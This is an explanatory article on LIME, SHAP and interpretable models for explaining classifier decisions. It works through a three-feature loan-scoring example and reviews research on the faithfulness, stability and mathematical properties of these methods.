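# LIME, SHAP and transparent models: explaining what a classifier decided

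## Two ways to account for a classifier's decision

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a single decision of a machine-learning classifier, such as refusing a loan or flagging a medical scan. In their general form, both work without examining the classifier's internal workings. An analyst feeds the classifier altered copies of the input, records how the output changes, and produces a short list of the parts of the input that affected it most. The methods belong to a field called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which developed because many of the most accurate classifiers are too complicated for people to understand. The other way to account for a decision is to build a classifier that people can understand without a separate explanation. Researchers disagree about when an explanation added afterwards is good enough, especially for decisions about parole, credit and medical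 treatment.

### Classifiers, features and scores

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to a class. For example, it might label a loan application "will repay" or "will default", or a photograph "wolf" or "husky". The input consists of features, each a single variable such as an income, the presence of a word in a text, or a patch of an image. Most classifiers output a score before they output a class. The score can usually be read as a probability, and whoever runs the system picks the cut-off above which the answer is yes.

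Take a made-up lender whose classifier has three yes/no features: steady income (A), low debt (B) and long credit history (C). Each equals 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the score is

f = 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.3AB

Every applicant starts at 0.2. Steady income adds 0.3 and low debt adds 0.1. An applicant with both gets another 0.3, because the product AB equals 1 only when A and B both do. Credit history does not appear in the formula at all, although the lender collects it. So there are eight kinds of applicant but only four scores:

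| Steady income (A) | Low debt (B) | Score, whatever C is |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 |
| no | yes | 0.3 |
| yes | no | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 |

Anyone can follow this model with a pencil. A decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions about the features, can be much larger and still be readable. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Breiman (2001) recalled growing a large tree from Colorado court records in the late 1970s to find out why criminal cases took so long. He showed it to the state's judges. One of its questions singled out one district with longer delays, and on the way out he heard one judge tell another that he had always known that district was slow. The judges could read a finding directly from the tree and compare it with what they knew.

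A random forest is more accurate than a single tree but harder to interpret. It consists of many trees, each built with some randomness, and outputs the class that most of them predict. In Breiman's tests, a forest misclassified 3.4% of handwritten or printed letters, compared with 12.4% for a single tree, though the gain was slight on a set of diabetes records (24.2% against 25.3%). Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F. Each tree in a forest is still a flow chart, but the decision combines the results of a hundred charts with different questions in different orders, so no single path explains it.

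*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, included a forest of 1,000 trees that sorted product reviews into positive and negative. Even reading every tree would not explain a decision, because the features were averaged word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that together encode what words mean but have no plain-language meaning individually. Neural networks combine both difficulties. They pass the input through layers of arithmetic, often with millions of learned weights, and each layer works on the results of the one before. Someone who did every multiplication by hand would get the network's score without learning why it was high.

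*Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) traces the name "black box" to this large number of operations. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also counts proprietary models as black boxes. Its main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The formula behind COMPAS might be simple, but outsiders cannot inspect it.

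### Explaining afterwards, or building a model to be read

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate procedure produces after training. A transparent model has a structure that shows how it reaches each decision. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) wrote that transparency concerns how a model works, while post-hoc explanation concerns what else we can learn from it. He noted that people offer only post-hoc explanations, because they give reasons for what they did without access to the workings of their brains.

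On Lipton's strictest definition, a model is transparent if a person can take the input and the model and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan formula meets this standard easily, but a tree with thousands of branches does not. Lipton argued that a compact neural network could be easier to follow than a sufficiently large tree or linear model. Transparency therefore depends on the model's size and on whether its features mean anything to the reader, as well as on the type of model. Researchers also use the related terms differently. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can read directly, while many others use it interchangeably with "explainable". *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that the field still had no agreed definition of either word.

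*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) points out some practical advantages of post-hoc methods. They cannot harm a model's accuracy, because they don't change the model, and an investigator can apply them long after the event, for instance in a lawsuit. The drawback is that the explanation is separate from the model and may not match it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, notes that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For a complex model, Lundberg and Lee use a simpler "explanation model", which they define as an interpretable approximation of the original. Most disputes about LIME and SHAP are about what that approximation keeps, what it drops, and whether the user can tell.

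An explanation can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the whole model. In the loan example, low debt adds 0.4 for an applicant with a steady income (0.9 instead of 0.5) but only 0.1 for one without (0.3 instead of 0.2). Both figures are correct locally, but neither describes the classifier as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a feature can matter a great deal across a model and hardly at all in a particular case, or the reverse.

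Methods also differ in how much access to the classifier they need. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so the same tool works on a forest, a neural network or a secret formula, as long as the owner allows queries. Model-specific methods use the classifier's internals. Many use a network's gradients, which measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each input, and some need every weight. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats timing, access and coverage as independent of one another. SHAP supports this, since it is always post-hoc, but Lundberg and Lee described both a model-agnostic version and faster ones for particular types of model.

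### How the field developed

Readable models came first. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace scoring systems, in which a person adds up a few points, to criminal-justice work in the 1920s, and date the first decision-tree algorithm to 1963. By 1990 statisticians also had generalized additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature. Early artificial intelligence programs that reasoned by explicit rules could print a trace of their steps. MYCIN, a rule-based system that helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, could answer questions about its advice, as *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) recounts. Physicians ignored medical expert systems that gave no rationale, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). From the mid-1980s researchers pursued predictive accuracy with neural networks, and later with forests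 and other ensembles, and black boxes spread. By 1995 some researchers were already fitting simple models to imitate complex ones. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for the programme that gave the field its popular name, XAI. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), listed interpretable models as one strategy and experiments on a finished black box as another, and cited LIME, published that same year, as an example of the latter. SHAP followed in 2017. Rudin objected that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explained black boxes, an argument that circulated in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2019. In 2026 Afroogh and colleagues, several dozen researchers from universities and companies, called for the field to move away from post-hoc explanation of complex models and towards verifying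 what they output.

### Faithful, stable, plausible

An explanation can be good in one respect and worthless in another, and much confusion comes from judging it by the wrong one.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When it labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow. This explanation describes the classifier correctly, and it alerts the user to the fault because snow is an absurd reason to call an animal a wolf.

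Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Suppose an applicant with all three advantages gets a score of 0.9, and a loan officer tells her that her long credit history helped. She will probably believe it, since lenders often consider credit history. But the explanation is false for this lender, because changing C from 1 to 0 leaves the score at 0.9. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction about reoffending.

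They also show why it is not enough to check that explanations help people. A text classifier's "explanation" could highlight random meaningful words whenever the classifier is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers. The example is far-fetched, but the same problem applies to ordinary user studies, where better decisions are evidence that an explanation is useful but not that it is true.

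Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when something that should not matter changes. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the two versions looked almost identical. The network's probability for "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map of the pixels that supposedly mattered changed a great deal. This suggests a flaw in the map, though instability can also come from the classifier. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola grant that if a classifier relies on background noise, someone debugging it may want an explanation that includes the noise. Stability alone also proves little, because a procedure that answered "steady income" for every applicant to every lender would be perfectly stable.

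Faithfulness is the hardest of these qualities to check because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words an explanation marks as important and seeing whether the prediction changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. With a classifier as small as the lender's, an explanation can be checked directly against the formula.

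### Dividing a score of 0.9

LIME and SHAP usually present their results as attributions. An attribution is a number assigned to a feature to say how much it contributed to one prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that both methods, along with several others, give explanations of the same form: a starting value plus one number for each feature, which together equal or approximate the score. For the applicant with A = B = C = 1, an exact explanation of this kind has to satisfy

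0.9 = start + (share of A) + (share of B) + (share of C)

The formula for f suggests giving credit history a share of zero and starting from 0.2, the score of an applicant with none of the three advantages, which leaves 0.7 to divide. But we could instead start from the average applicant's score. If all four combinations of income and debt are equally common, that score is 0.475, which leaves 0.425 to divide.

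The starting score is still 0.2 and the applicant's score is 0.9, so there is 0.7 to divide between steady income and low debt. Taking away one advantage at a time and measuring how far the score falls gives too large a total. Without steady income the score falls to 0.3, a loss of 0.6, and without low debt it falls to 0.5, a loss of 0.4, so the losses add up to 1.0. The total is too small if we instead start with an applicant who has neither advantage, since steady income alone adds 0.3 and low debt alone adds 0.1, for a total of 0.4.

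The difficulty is how to divide the 0.3 that appears only when both advantages are present. Removing each feature separately counts it twice, and adding each feature separately to an applicant who has none never counts it. Splitting it equally gives steady income 0.45 and low debt 0.25. Splitting it in proportion to what each adds alone, three to one, gives 0.525 and 0.175. Both divisions add up to 0.7 and give credit history zero, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either.

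## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, collects the classifier's scores for many altered copies of one input, fits a linear model to those scores, and reports the linear model's weights as attributions. The linear model is a surrogate, meant to approximate the classifier only near that input. How the lender's shared 0.3 is divided between steady income and low debt depends on which copies are included in the fit and how much each one counts.

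### From one input to a short list of weights

LIME first describes the input in parts that a person can recognise, which need not be the features the classifier uses. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use words as the parts, even if the classifier works on word embeddings. For images, they use superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. LIME marks each part 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, so the original input is a row of ones.

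The program then makes altered copies by turning some of the ones into zeros at random. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how this works for text. The program picks how many distinct words to remove, with every number equally likely, then picks the words and deletes every occurrence of them. For images, it usually paints over each missing patch with the patch's average colour. The classifier then scores each copy for the class in question. Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest from 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, Google's image network.

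Copies that resemble the original count for more. The weight of a copy z of the input x is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. The untouched input has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. With a small σ it falls quickly, so only the nearest copies matter.

The explanation is the model g, out of a family of simple models, that makes this sum as small as possible:

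L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The loss L is the sum, over all copies, of the squared difference between the classifier's score and the surrogate's prediction, weighted by π(z). A low loss means that the surrogate tracks the classifier closely on the copies with large weights. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which could be the depth of a surrogate tree or the number of nonzero weights in a linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero for up to K nonzero weights and to infinity for any more, which limits the explanation to K weights. Without this limit, the explanation for a document with 300 different words would have 300 weights.

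Finding the best K features exactly would mean trying every combination, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximated the search with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights, which forces many of them to exactly zero. They started with a penalty high enough to make every weight zero and lowered it until K features had nonzero weights. Lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, so they then refitted those K features by weighted least squares without the penalty.

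The LIME package, which most people use, differs slightly from the paper. According to its documentation, it adds features one at a time by default for explanations of up to six features. For longer explanations, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. Lasso is available but isn't the default. The last step is ridge regression, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

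### The loan applicant under LIME

Take the applicant with A = B = C = 1 and a score of 0.9, and let "absent" mean 0. There are only eight possible copies, so nothing has to be random. If all eight count equally, the best linear fit is

g = 0.125 + 0.45A + 0.25B + 0C

Each weight here is the average score of the copies that have the feature minus the average score of those that lack it. Copies with steady income average 0.7 and copies without it average 0.25, so steady income gets a weight of 0.45. For low debt the averages are 0.6 and 0.35, so the weight is 0.25. Credit history makes no difference to the average and correctly gets a weight of zero.

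The fit splits the shared 0.3 equally between the two features. But it predicts 0.125 + 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.825 for an applicant whose real score is 0.9, because a linear formula cannot include a bonus that requires both features at once. Its prediction is 0.075 too high or too low for every kind of applicant. The surrogate still accounts for 92% of the variation in the scores, as measured by R², the usual measure of fit.

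Now let the kernel favour nearby copies, with D² equal to the number of advantages a copy has lost:

| Kernel width σ | Steady income | Low debt | Intercept | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large (equal weights) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.825 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.39 | −0.09 | 0.90 |
| approaching 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

As the kernel narrows, the weights approach 0.6 and 0.4, the amounts by which the score drops when each advantage is removed on its own. The surrogate now matches this applicant's score, but it predicts a probability of −0.1 for the applicant with no advantages, where the lender's formula gives 0.2.

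All of these rows are valid. The top one describes how the score varies across all the copies, and the bottom one describes what this applicant could lose from a single change. The classifier is the same throughout. The width σ defines what counts as "local", and the person running LIME (or whoever set the default) chooses σ, so "local" is a setting rather than a property of the classifier.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved a general version of this. If a simple surrogate fits a more complex classifier well in one neighbourhood of an input, there is always another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple model of the whole classifier. So it makes no sense to ask for the best explanation of a decision without specifying the neighbourhood.

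There is also a limit to how local LIME can get, because even its nearest copies are missing a whole word or image patch. A kernel can give more distant copies less weight, but it cannot create closer ones. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured how far LIME's copies lie from the original on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. Treating each image as a vector of pixel values, they found a typical distance of about 0.7 times the length of the original image's vector.

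Shrinking σ does not always get a user to the bottom row of the table either. With 20 patches, only about two random copies in 100,000 keep at least 19 of them. Tan and colleagues calculated that with σ at 0.25 and straight-line distance, a copy missing one patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy missing half of them about 10⁻⁷⁰. The data then carry so little weight that the ridge penalty pushes all the coefficients towards zero. The size of this effect depends on the distance measure. The 2016 paper names straight-line distance for images, but the software's default is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two rows of numbers. With that default, a copy missing half its patches has a weight of about 0.5.

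### Tables and bins

It is not obvious what it would mean for an income to be absent, as a word can be absent from a text. By default, the LIME package sorts the values in every continuous column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. A 1 means "in the same bin as this applicant", and the explanation gives a weight to a condition such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000".

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the default code works. For each column of each copy, the code picks one of the four bins at random and draws a value from inside it. The copy's distance from the original depends only on how many columns landed in a different bin. The kernel width is fairly large, given in the documentation as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

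As a result, LIME gives the same explanation, apart from random noise, to any two applicants who share all their bins. With the bin above, it treats incomes of 31,000 and 44,000 as the same, even if the classifier scores them very differently. Incomes of 44,000 and 46,000 fall in different bins and can get quite different explanations. As Garreau and von Luxburg note, one surrogate cannot match two different scores, so LIME's weights need not add up to the score they are supposed to explain. Users can ask for narrower bins or switch binning off, but then they lose the bins' readable ranges.

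### Choosing examples that represent the whole model

One explanation reveals little about a classifier's general behaviour, and reading thousands is impractical. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"), which selects a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the features the classifier relies on.

SP-LIME starts by explaining every input in a collection and putting the sizes of the weights in a table, with one row per input and one column per word. A word's overall importance is the square root of the sum of its column, so words that matter in many inputs rank high. The coverage of a set of inputs is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME first picks the input with the highest coverage, then the one that adds the most to it, and so on until it has as many as the user is willing to read.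 An input explained by the same words as one already picked adds nothing, so SP-LIME skips it. This greedy method doesn't always find the best set, but it guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Coverage records whether a feature appears in a selected explanation, but not how it affects the prediction. In the lender's case, the explanation for the applicant with all three advantages already covers income and debt. An applicant with low debt but no steady income would add no coverage, even though low debt helps her far less than it helps the first applicant. A reader of SP-LIME's selection could therefore miss the interaction between income and debt. Ribeiro and colleagues left the image version for later work because a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another.

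### The 2016 experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers whose workings they already knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, restricting each prediction to at most ten words. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of the words the classifiers had used. A rival method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word from a tree's input often leaves the prediction unchanged. The test was fairly easy for LIME, since a sparse logistic regression is close to an ideal case for a linear surrogate. It also measured only whether LIME found the right words, not whether it weighted them correctly.

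The next experiments asked whether explanations reveal a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one on posts from online newsgroups to tell Christianity from atheism. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts. LIME's explanations, however, featured words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. To see how the classifier would do elsewhere, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each side, and its accuracy fell to 57.3%, not far above guessing. They also trained a version on data from which they had removed many of these misleading features:

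| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone choosing by test accuracy would have deployed the wrong classifier. In each condition, 100 crowd workers without training in machine learning saw explanations of both classifiers, with six words for each of six documents, and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. They were good at picking the cleaned classifier in all conditions, and did best when LIME produced the explanations and SP-LIME chose the documents. The experiment shows that explanations were a better guide than test accuracy here, but because every condition included explanations, it doesn't show how workers would have done by reading the documents alone.

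Other workers improved the original classifier by marking words in its explanations that it should not use. After each round, Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words. Over three rounds, a chain of workers, each continuing from the last, spent about 11 minutes in total and removed about 200 words. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the workers knew that those pages existed.

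The best-known experiment used the classifier that labelled animals as wolves when there was snow in the picture. The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. The two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without any. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, and then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations:

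| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a large shift, though from a small group. No comparison group looked at the same pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. LIME is also well suited to exposing this flaw, since snow fills whole patches of an image.

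### What the coefficients converge to

Such experiments show that LIME can find a planted fault, but not what its coefficients mean in general. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, gave the first mathematical answer, for a slightly simplified version of LIME on tables and a classifier whose score is a linear formula. LIME's coefficients vary from run to run when there are too few copies, but settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. Each value is proportional to the partial derivative of the score, meaning how steeply the score rises with that feature. Features that the formula ignores get zero.

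The constant of proportionality differs between features, though, and depends on the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the formula f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which depends equally strongly on x₁ and x₂ and does not use the other eight features. At a width of 1, LIME's coefficients for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, only the coefficient for x₂ fell to zero, so a user would have concluded that x₂ played no part in the decision.

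The bins cause this. For a linear formula, a feature's coefficient reflects the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the input's bin and its weighted average outside it. Changing the width changes both averages. At some widths they can be equal, which makes the coefficient zero however much the feature matters.

In their second paper, Garreau and von Luxburg analysed the default software, and this fault disappeared. For a linear formula, the default coefficients do not depend on the width. They still depend on the bins, because each coefficient equals the feature's true weight multiplied by the gap between the average value in the input's bin and the average across the other bins. Suppose the values of a feature are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input lies near the middle. With four bins, the gap is about 3.3 or −3.3. With five bins, the input falls in the central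 one, whose values average to zero, as do those in the other four combined, so the gap is zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg tested this case with ten features, moving from four bins to five reduced all ten coefficients to zero.

The width also matters in the default software when the classifier is not linear. Garreau and von Luxburg varied it for a model trained on wine data and saw one coefficient change sign. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same for text, where the word "came" counted against a prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the width and thought the default for text was unsatisfactory, whereas Garreau and von Luxburg thought the default for tabular data was reasonable. The developers of ELI5, a separate library with its own version of LIME, warn that a different neighbourhood size can produce the opposite explanation.

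LIME also has some reassuring theoretical properties. It gives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the classifier doesn't use, whether or not the classifier is linear. Its explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so its explanation of a random forest is the average of its explanations of the trees. For a linear text classifier, a word's coefficient is roughly the classifier's weight for that word times a measure of how prominent the word is in the document. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) showed that when the classifier's score varies smoothly, a patch's coefficient is similar to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. The integrated gradients method adds up a network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one.

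### Where a linear surrogate fails

Ribeiro and colleagues named two limits of LIME. First, the readable parts may be unable to express the classifier's reason. A classifier might label sepia-toned photographs "retro", but no list of patches can convey that, because the tone covers the whole picture. Second, if the score bends sharply even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the user the result, and the software returns an R² value. This check can miss important omissions, as the surrogate for the lender's applicant had a fit of 92% but left out the whole interaction between income and debt.

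Interactions of this sort are common in images, where neighbouring patches often carry the same information. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) explained a photograph that a network classed as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. LIME gave the two most important patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch uncovered, the probability was 77%. Uncovering the second as well raised it to 81%, an increase of 0.04, far below the patch's weight of 0.3. They proposed using small trees as surrogates instead, because a tree can represent such interactions.

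*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a harder case, a model that uses one pair of features when a switch feature is negative and a different pair when it is positive. For an input on the negative side, the second pair has no influence on the score unless the switch changes. LIME has trouble identifying the right pair because it also changes the switch when it makes altered copies of the input, so some of the scores it fits come from the positive side. Amoukou and Brunel count this as an error. One could also say that LIME is describing a wider neighbourhood than they had in mind, but a user who sees only the list of weights cannot know that.

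*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys variants of LIME, including versions for graphs, time series and survival models. Most still fit a simple model to weighted, altered copies of the input, which requires choosing the weights. Lundberg and Lee also kept this regression, but derived its weights from a rule in game theory.

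## SHAP: dividing a prediction among the features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the gap between a classifier's score and a starting score among the features. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change in the score when it is added. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among the players of a cooperative game. Lundberg and Lee's version treats the features as the players and the gap as the winnings. Others had already applied the rule to models. One earlier method retrained the model on every subset of the features, whereas SHAP keeps the trained model and changes only its inputs.

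### Every order of joining

Take the lender's applicant with all three advantages, and again let "absent" mean 0, so that the score starts at 0.2. If steady income joins before low debt, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, and low debt then raises it to 0.9. If low debt joins first, it adds only 0.1, and steady income adds 0.6. Credit history adds nothing whenever it joins. Three features can join in six orders:

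| Orders | Steady income (A) adds | Low debt (B) adds | Credit history (C) adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three with A before B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The three with B before A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each order takes the score from 0.2 to 0.9, so each row adds up to 0.7, and so do the averages. The 0.3 that requires both advantages goes to whichever joins second. Each is second in half the orders, so each gets 0.15.

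For the general formula, let M be the number of features and let v(S) be the payoff of a subset S, meaning the score when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: they can line up in |S|! ways, the features after i in (M − |S| − 1)! ways, and all the features in M! ways. For steady income, the subsets are the empty one, {B}, {C} and {B, C}, which gives

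(1/3)(0.3) + (1/6)(0.6) + (1/6)(0.3) + (1/3)(0.6) = 0.45

Every subset size gets the same total weight, here a third. When there are many features, a single middle-sized subset gets very little weight, because the total for its size is divided among so many subsets.

### Why this division and not another

Lundberg and Lee defended the rule with three properties that they thought any attribution should have.

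- Local accuracy, also known as completeness: the starting value and the attributions add up to the score.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input being explained gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset, its attribution does not fall.

Missingness is mostly a technical condition, and every method that Lundberg and Lee compared already met it. Credit history gets zero because it adds nothing to the prediction, whatever order the features are added in. Missingness isn't the reason, since this applicant does have a long credit history.

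Consistency does more to rule out alternatives to the Shapley value. One alternative was to split the shared 0.3 in proportion to what each feature adds alone, which gives steady income 0.525. If the lender raises the points for low debt from 0.1 to 0.2 and changes nothing else, steady income still adds 0.3 for an applicant without low debt and 0.6 for one with it. But its share of the shared 0.3 drops from three quarters to three fifths, so its attribution drops from 0.525 to 0.48, which violates consistency. Its Shapley value stays at 0.45.

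The Shapley value is the only additive attribution that has all three properties and is also symmetric, meaning that two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same attribution. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of their theorem, arguing that consistency implied it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, a rule that removes the features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop. This rule has all three properties, but it gives steady income 0.6 and low debt 0.1 if income is removed first, and 0.3 and 0.4 if debt is. The weights in Lundberg and Lee's printed formula were also wrong. In a small case that van Batenburg gives, they produce attributions that add up to 1 for a score of 2.

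Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit. In one story, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. In another, three men who got 5, 4 and 0 questions right won $5 between them, because the prize depended on the best result. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom's Shapley value is 1. The men's Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers, from 30 people for the first story and 52 for the second, agreed much better with SHAP than with rival methods, including LIME. This is evidence that people find the division fair when they already know the rule behind the score, but it doesn't show how well they would understand a classifier they don't know.

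### Two references, two sets of numbers

The theorem gives a unique way to divide the total once someone has chosen a payoff for every subset of features, but it doesn't specify those payoffs. A classifier normally doesn't supply them either, because it can't score an applicant with some features missing. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that one prediction therefore has many possible Shapley values, depending on the payoff.

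Setting absent features to 0 is one choice. Another is to average the score over a population, letting the absent features take the values that people in it have. Suppose that A and B are independent and that each is true for half the population:

| Features present | Payoff with an all-zero reference | Payoff averaged over the population |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.2 | 0.475 |
| A only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
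| B only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the population payoff, steady income adds 0.225 if it joins before low debt and 0.3 if it joins after, for an average of 0.2625. Low debt adds 0.125 or 0.2, for an average of 0.1625. The two explanations of the same score are

0.9 = 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.25 + 0

0.9 = 0.475 + 0.2625 + 0.1625 + 0

Both are complete, and both are correct for their payoff. The first explains the difference between this applicant and one with no advantages. The second compares her with the average applicant, who is already halfway to having each advantage, so there is less to explain. Steady income's share of the total also falls from 64% to 62%, because the bonus for having both advantages shrinks more than the rest.

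Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, call the first kind of payoff "baseline" and the second "interventional". A third kind, the conditional payoff, averages only over people who share the values of the features that are present. It equals the interventional payoff when the features are independent, but the two can differ when the features are correlated. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional payoff and then assumed independence to make it easier to compute, so most SHAP software returns interventional values.

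### KernelSHAP: LIME's regression with other weights

LIME and the Shapley formula look unrelated, but Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it uses the right weights. The method they built on this, KernelSHAP, drops LIME's complexity penalty and gives a copy with k of the M features present the weight

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of subsets of size k. This is the Shapley kernel. It is infinite for the copy with no features and for the copy with all of them, which forces the surrogate to match the starting score and the applicant's score exactly. While preparing the paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that an equivalent result had already appeared in econometrics in 1988.

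For the lender, the six copies between these extremes each have a weight of 1/3. With an all-zero reference, the best fit is g = 0.2 + 0.45A + 0.25B + 0C. It is exact for applicants with both A and B or neither, and 0.15 too high for those with only one of them. LIME with equal weights gave the same coefficients for A and B but a lower intercept. The coefficients match only because no bonus in this model needs more than two features. If a bonus needed all three, SHAP would give each feature a third of it, and equally weighted LIME would give each a quarter.

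The kernels differ more when there are more features. LIME gives a copy less weight the more features it is missing, but the Shapley kernel is symmetrical, so a copy with one feature left gets the same weight as a copy with one feature missing. With 15 features, each of these copies gets about 1,700 times as much weight as a copy with seven features left.

Han and colleagues treat LIME and KernelSHAP as the same kind of local approximation with different neighbourhoods. Bordt and von Luxburg object that Shapley values are not local, because they don't depend on how the classifier behaves close to the input. They disagree largely about what "local" means. KernelSHAP fits a surrogate to altered copies of one input, but those copies contain values from the background data, which can be very different from the applicant's own. A SHAP value for an income of 40,000 therefore doesn't estimate how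 the prediction would change if the income were 41,000.

### When exact values are feasible

The formula uses the payoff of every subset of features, and M features have 2ᴹ subsets. The lender's classifier has 8 subsets, a classifier with 20 features has about a million, and one with 30 has about a billion. Each payoff may be an average over many background examples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact evaluation at about 20 features.

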